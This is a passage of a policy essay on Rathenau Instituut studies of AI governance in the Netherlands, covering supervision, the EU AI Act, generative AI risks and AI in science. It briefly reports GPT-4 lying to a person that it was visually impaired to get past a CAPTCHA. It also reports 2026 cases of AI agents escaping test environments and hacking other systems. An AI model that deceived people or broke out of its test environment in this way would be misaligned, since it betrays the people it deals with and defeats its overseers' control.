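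In March 2020 the Rathenau Instituut added to these conditions in a message to parliament, *Zeven acties voor verantwoord innoveren met AI* ("Seven actions for responsible innovation with AI"). Before using AI, an organisation should ask whether the benefit to society justifies the intrusion on people's rights, and whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same result. Purchasing conditions should include data minimisation, which means collecting no more personal data than the purpose requires. Developers often object that AI needs a lot of data, but the institute replied that some algorithms can learn from data that stay where they are, for example on patients' own devices. If a system is too complex for anyone to explain its decisions, the organisation should use a different one.

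That last condition has become harder to meet since 2020. Developers still cannot fully trace how a large language model arrives at an answer, so an official who followed the advice strictly would keep such models out of decisions about citizens. Purchasing conditions also don't cover software that the government does not buy, such as a program a private employer uses to screen applicants.

Even a system that is open to inspection may fall under several laws at once. The 2022 paper gives the example of political micro-targeting, in which a party uses data about voters to show different online advertisements to small groups. This involves privacy, electoral, media, consumer and competition law. Suppose a platform shows a party's advertisement only to voters who seem anxious about crime. The data protection authority can check whether the platform was allowed to use their data, and the competition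 authority can examine the platform's market power, but neither judges whether the campaign was fair. The Rathenau Instituut therefore wanted supervisors to work together, nationally and in Europe, and advised the committee to keep checking how the Netherlands organised supervision after parliament had passed a law.

Dutch supervisors have since planned along similar lines. The data protection authority took on a coordinating role for algorithms in 2023. *Position Paper rondetafelgesprek over toezicht en normuitleg AI*, which the national inspectorate for digital infrastructure (RDI) wrote for the House in 2024, describes the supervisors' plans for the EU AI Act. The Act sets duties according to the risk of a system. The RDI chaired a working group of more than twenty supervisors and, with the data protection authority, was coordinating their advice to the ministries.

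The supervisors wanted each sector's existing authority to take the lead in supervising AI there, because it knows the sector's risks. The financial markets authority and the central bank would supervise AI in finance, the health inspectorate would supervise it in medical devices, and the transport inspectorate would supervise it in traffic management. Coordinating bodies such as the RDI would share expertise. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models.

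The AI Act goes further than purchasing conditions could, because it also covers systems that private companies buy. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, supervisors can demand a system's documentation and training data, and its source code if other checks are not enough. They may not have enough staff to review all this material. The RDI said effective supervision requires enough money and staff, and suggested that central funding might work better than a separate budget from each ministry. It also asked for a law requiring supervisors to cooperate and allowing them to exchange information. At that point the government still had to designate the supervisors, although some of the Act's deadlines were close.

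This is close to what Kool and her co-authors proposed in 2017, but it only partly answers their question about who watches for discrimination. Employers in every sector use hiring software, and the RDI's paper does not name a supervisor for it. Cooperation will not remove every conflict either. In *Decent Digitisation*, Eduard Nazarski, the director of Amnesty International Netherlands, described a dilemma in predictive policing, in which the police can either accept skewed records or link more databases about citizens. An authority that wants to detect discrimination may need data that a privacy authority wants to keep separate.

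### Does politics dwell too much on harm?

On 2 March 2020 Beers, the chief executive of Techleap, which supports Dutch start-ups, spoke to the House's temporary committee on the digital future. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een rondetafelgesprek* (2020), he acknowledged that cybercrime and the misuse of data were real problems, but thought they received far too much attention compared with opportunities such as home heart recordings that might prevent a heart attack. He said politicians found the technology unsettling and responded with prohibitions, which made people more afraid of it. He wanted the government to say what it did want, act faster and bring in more expertise.

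The director of NLdigital, the trade association for the digital sector, had also noticed the attention to the downsides of digital technology. Chris van Dam, a Christian Democrat member of the committee, recognised the problem but defended his colleagues. He said politicians deal with what concerns voters, which is often a particular incident.

The institute had answered this in *Directed digitalisation*, two years before the hearing. Kool and colleagues counted quality of life, sustainability and efficient services among the values that innovation should serve, alongside privacy and autonomy. On this view, a government that fails to use a helpful technology in healthcare also neglects public values. *Urgent Upgrade* had described how the Senate considerably delayed the introduction of the smart energy meter by blocking two bills, partly because of privacy. If the designers had dealt with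 privacy earlier, households might have had the benefits sooner.

This answers only part of Beers's complaint. It explains why attention to harm can help innovation, but his point was about proportion. Kool and her co-authors did not try to weigh the heart attacks that remote monitoring might prevent against the privacy that patients would give up. A member of parliament voting on such a system needs to know both.

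Beers was less convincing when he said that rules do not create trust, because his own example suggests that they can. He told the committee he would love to send his DNA to the American company 23andMe to learn his risk of 150 diseases, but had not done so because nothing guaranteed that the data would never be used against him. In 2025 the company filed for bankruptcy, and its customers' genetic data went up for sale with the rest of the business.

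## Generative AI: the 2023 study and what followed

Generative AI produces text, images, sound or code at a user's request. In December 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, the Rathenau Instituut published *Generative AI*, a short study that the interior ministry had asked for. The Dutch original was followed by an English version in 2024. Jurriën Hamer was the first author and Kool the second, followed by Bo Hijstek, Quirine van Eeden and Djurre Das. They reviewed the literature, interviewed eight experts, most of them professors, and held a workshop with twelve officials from five ministries. None of the interviewees worked for a company that builds generative AI models. Few researchers had yet studied the technology in use, so much of the study reports what scholars, companies and journalists expected of it.

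Kool also discussed the findings publicly in the Rathenau Instituut's *Risks of generative AI necessitate restraint in use*. She warned that politicians had to act at once, but that policy would take time to have an effect. Until then, she said, people and organisations would have to judge for themselves whether their use of generative AI was responsible.

### Four roles, and what has changed since

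A large language model calculates the most likely next word in a text. Its developers collect an enormous amount of text, filter it, train the model on it, and then fine-tune the model using people's ratings of its answers. They can then adapt the same model for a hospital or a bank with relatively little extra work, whereas earlier AI systems could usually do only the one task they had learned. But a prejudice that the model picks up in training can reappear in every product that uses it.

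The Rathenau Instituut described four roles for generative AI. It is a learning tool when a student asks it to explain a physics principle, and a production tool when a teacher has it write a test. It is a problem solver when chemists use it to search for a new drug among at least 10²³ possible molecules. It is an "experience tool" when people talk to it for company, for example through the digital friend app Replika.

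How much an error matters depends on the AI's role. An invented fact in a first draft takes an editor some time to fix, but in an operating theatre it can kill a patient. A digital friend can be good company even when it gets facts wrong, so the concern there is how the friendship affects the user.

Some of the team's judgements about what generative AI can do are out of date. The most independent behaviour they described was booking an airline ticket or trading shares through a link to another program. By October 2026, according to the Rathenau Instituut's *AI in de wetenschap 5* ("AI in science 5"), theoretical physicists could use groups of AI agents to narrow down a research question, generate data, write code and help with the article.

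In 2023 the team also regarded solving hard scientific problems with generative AI as a hope, and questioned how far a statistical system could represent concepts and causes. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a single model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, October 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*).

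The warning about errors has held up better. In May 2026, a researcher at the institute wrote in *Universities must act now to regulate AI-use in science* that generative AI still often produced biased and inaccurate analyses.

### Three groups of risk and two pressures on democracy

The first group of risks concerns safety, which the Rathenau Instituut took to include privacy and discrimination. OpenAI had said it could not yet delete or correct personal data in its models on request. In 2021 criminals needed about two minutes of recorded speech to clone a voice, but by 2023 they needed only a few seconds. Developers could not guarantee that a model would not discriminate, because the known methods for carefully cleaning training data worked only on smaller datasets.

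The second group concerns human development. People often learn a difficult skill by first doing simpler work, so a student who has never written an essay from start to finish may not be able to improve one that a chatbot wrote. This is less of a risk for an experienced writer. The team also asked whether people who get used to an endlessly patient chatbot would forget how to deal with each other, and whether art would become more uniform if every painter started from an AI-generated draft.

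The third group is about who benefits and who bears the burdens. Writers and artists supplied much of the training material but could not trace whether a developer had used their work. People in low-wage countries read violent and obscene text for little money so that the models would produce less of it. The team repeated the institute's older view that technology usually takes over some of the tasks in a job, but noted that these now included non-routine office tasks.

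Kool and her co-authors thought these risks together put democracy under pressure in two ways. One is through public debate. Software can rewrite news articles and publish them without human involvement, and a malicious group can flood a public consultation or a politician's mailbox with messages that seem to come from worried citizens.

The other pressure is the power of a few companies, which decide who may use a model, at what price, and what content is filtered out. Schools, hospitals and universities come to depend on these companies. According to the estimate the team used, training a large model from scratch cost about $100 million, more than many universities could afford. Scientists therefore had to work with models whose training data they could not inspect, and they could hardly check the companies' claims about those models.

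The overview is broad, but it does not rank the risks or estimate how likely they are. An official who can fund only one new team of inspectors could not tell from it whether to start with cloned voices or biased hiring software.

### Alignment and extinction

The word "alignment" has two meanings in the study. One is the routine work of adjusting a model so that it gives fewer offensive or illegal answers. The other is the "alignment problem", the possibility that highly autonomous systems will pursue goals on a large scale that neither their developers nor their users intend.

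Some companies and experts believed that this could threaten the survival of humanity. Others considered the threat speculative and complained that discussing it distracted people from existing harms, such as disinformation and bias. The Rathenau Instituut described both camps and sided with neither, but its team found some of the evidence worrying. In one test, GPT-4 had to get past a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out robots, so it asked a person to solve it. When the person asked whether it was a robot, it answered that it was a human with a visual impairment.

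Neutrality was reasonable in a short study for officials, and some of the team's proposals make sense whichever camp is right. For example, they wanted the government to fund research into how models work internally, which could help a supervisor find the source of discrimination or help a developer discover that a model is pursuing a goal nobody gave it. But the team proposed nothing specifically for a model that escapes its developer's control, and their first policy option deals with products on the market.

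### Five options for the government

| Option | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Make it possible to take harmful applications off the market | Use the EU AI Act, and consider permits or compulsory consultation of a supervisor before release |
| Make the law fit for the future | Review the rules on privacy, discrimination, security, disinformation, copyright and competition |
| Invest in international policy | Work towards agreements that hold companies outside Europe to account |
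| Set an ambitious agenda for responsible generative AI | Fund public alternatives and research, and monitor the effects in each sector |
| Encourage public debate | Teach people about the risks, and discuss matters such as children's contact with chatbots |

The fourth option shows the gap between public and private budgets. The Dutch government had set aside €13.5 million for GPT-NL, a language model that TNO was to build with the national forensic institute and SURF, an IT cooperative. That is about a seventh of what the team estimated it would cost to train one large commercial model. TNO was still developing GPT-NL in May 2026.

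### How a supervisor could remove a system

The first option relies on a conformity assessment, a procedure from product safety law for checking that a product meets the legal requirements before it is sold. The AI Act was not yet final when the team wrote, so they described what it would probably require.

Suppose a company uses a language model to build a program that selects job applicants, and the law classes this use as high-risk. Before selling the program, the company must document its data, its security and the risks to people's rights, and take measures against bias. It must then check the program against the requirements itself or, for some types of system, have an independent body do so.

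Under a proposal by the European Parliament, an employer who bought the program would also have to assess how it might affect applicants' rights, since the developer cannot foresee every use. A supervisor could later investigate the company's assessment and take the program off the market if it did not meet the standards.

The Rathenau Instituut saw three weak points. Most makers and users of these systems did not know enough about human rights to check their own products. Supervisors would have far more work, because there are many providers and several authorities have to coordinate. The third weakness, which the team considered more fundamental, was that "do not discriminate" is an open norm, a general requirement that someone must make concrete before anyone can test for it. By contrast, an inspector can measure the radiation from a smartphone and compare it with a limit.

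An invented example shows why this is difficult. An employer has 70 vacancies and receives 100 applications from each of two groups. In group A, 50 applicants are qualified, and in group B, 20 are. A faultless program selects the 70 qualified applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Selected by the faultless program | 50 | 20 |
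| Selected if both groups must have the same rate | 35 | 35 |
| Qualified applicants rejected under the same rate | 15 | 0 |
| Unqualified applicants selected under the same rate | 0 | 15 |

The program passes if "do not discriminate" means that qualified people have the same chance in both groups, because it selects all of them. It fails if both groups must have the same selection rate, because it selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B. To pass the second test, the employer would have to turn away 15 qualified people from group A and hire 15 unqualified people from group B. No improvement to the software can make it pass both tests as long as the groups differ in this way.

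The first test takes the employer's idea of "qualified" for granted. If the employer demands ten years without a career break, many capable mothers will count as unqualified before the program processes any applications. The choice between the tests is therefore political. The team expected standards organisations and courts to make it in practice, and wanted politicians and citizens to stay involved.

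### The first option in 2026

Part of this option is now law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*).

The rules for high-risk applications, such as the hiring program, have proved harder to introduce. They were due to apply in August 2026, but in its Digital Omnibus of November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for recruitment and similar uses. One reason was that the technical standards were not ready. Kool and her co-authors had singled out this difficulty of turning open norms into something an inspector can test.

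The Commission's power to block a dangerous model from sale may also come too late, because a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Some lawyers argue that such tests fall under the law's exemption for research (The Next Web, October 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). If they are right, the Commission has little say over what happens during testing.

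These incidents also weaken the argument that loss of control is only speculation. A government can no longer leave the subject entirely to experts to debate, even though the incidents do not prove that AI will cause human extinction.

### What citizens and scientists told the institute

In the 2023 study the institute announced that it would invite members of the public to discuss the digital future. These citizen dialogues run from 2025 to 2027. Their project leader, Willemine Willems, told Van Trigt (2026), in *Burgerdialogen tonen ongemak over digitale toekomst* ("Citizen dialogues show unease about the digital future"), that she had so far found a good deal of unease and resistance. The institute urged policymakers to take these concerns seriously. Dialogues are a good way to learn why people object, but it takes a representative survey to find out how many people in the country share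 the objection.

According to EPTA's *AI and Science*, the institute also examined AI in science, in a project that ran from June 2025 to October 2026. For part of the project, it interviewed ten mathematicians and physicists at Dutch universities. They mainly used commercial chatbots, often paying for subscriptions themselves, and used them at nearly every stage of their work. Some relied on a model to find errors in the reasoning of a paper they were reviewing.

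The scientists used AI mainly because they are under pressure to publish and review a lot, and it saves time on both. Using it is sensible for each scientist, but it also makes papers easier to produce, so journals receive more of them and reviewers have more to read. This adds to the pressure and gives everyone a further reason to use AI.

In the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics of June 2026, a group of mathematicians objected to AI's influence, arguing that mathematics is about human understanding. Correct proofs by machines do not answer this objection, because a proof can show that a theorem is true without helping mathematicians understand why.

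On 31 March 2026 the Rathenau Instituut held a meeting on what policy should do about generative AI in science. *Beleidsinterventies voor wenselijke inzet van GenAI in het wetenschapssysteem van de toekomst* (2026) was the preparatory note. One group worked from a vision of science in 2040 in which researchers communicate with each other and AI models do so among themselves in a separate layer. The order of authors on a paper would lose its meaning. Funders would pay for data, infrastructure and models instead of individual researchers and projects, according to the institute's account of the meeting (Rathenau Instituut, 2026).

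Other experts did not want this. Monterie (2026), in *Diepe verdeeldheid over generatieve ai in de wetenschap* ("Deep division over generative AI in science"), described the project's final report, which sets out possible futures ranging from science built around AI to very limited use, with a legal ban on irresponsible applications. The institute named seven areas that need decisions, including research integrity, training, publishing and funding. It welcomed guidelines for using AI but thought them insufficient, because careers, funding and publishing were under strain before chatbots arrived.

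### Restraint or faster adoption

The 2023 study itself contains much of the case for faster adoption. Customer service workers, especially less experienced ones, did better when an AI system gave them suggestions during calls. Doctors could spend more time with patients if software wrote up their notes. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, expected "transformative" effects across the economy. While a hospital waits for lawyers to settle every question about copyright and privacy, both the hospital and its patients miss some of these benefits.

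The ZZD-coalitie, a campaign for careful and caring digitisation, criticised Dutch state secretary Willemijn Aerdts's AI vision for assuming that more AI and data centres are desirable. It wanted her to examine first whether this growth serves the public and justifies the environmental harm. The coalition is summarising a vision it opposes, but its question is fair, and advocates of restraint should likewise say whether waiting serves the public and justifies its drawbacks.

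In her 2023 warning, Kool left the decision largely to users until policy caught up. This is in tension with her earlier work, in which she and her colleagues stressed how little people can manage by themselves. The institute has since emphasized common rules more. In May 2026 it called for urgent guidelines on AI in research, as reported in Cursor's *Rathenau warns against irresponsible AI use in science*.

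Dutch universities advised their staff against using tools like ChatGPT but let them decide. *Universities must act now to regulate AI-use in science* questions whether it is fair to leave this choice to individual scientists. One extra publication can decide whether a young scientist gets a permanent job, and without common rules, those who follow the advice may lose that job to a colleague who ignores it. The article calls for universities to set rules quickly, and for parliament to decide how much energy use, dependence on American companies and poor working conditions abroad to accept in exchange for faster research.
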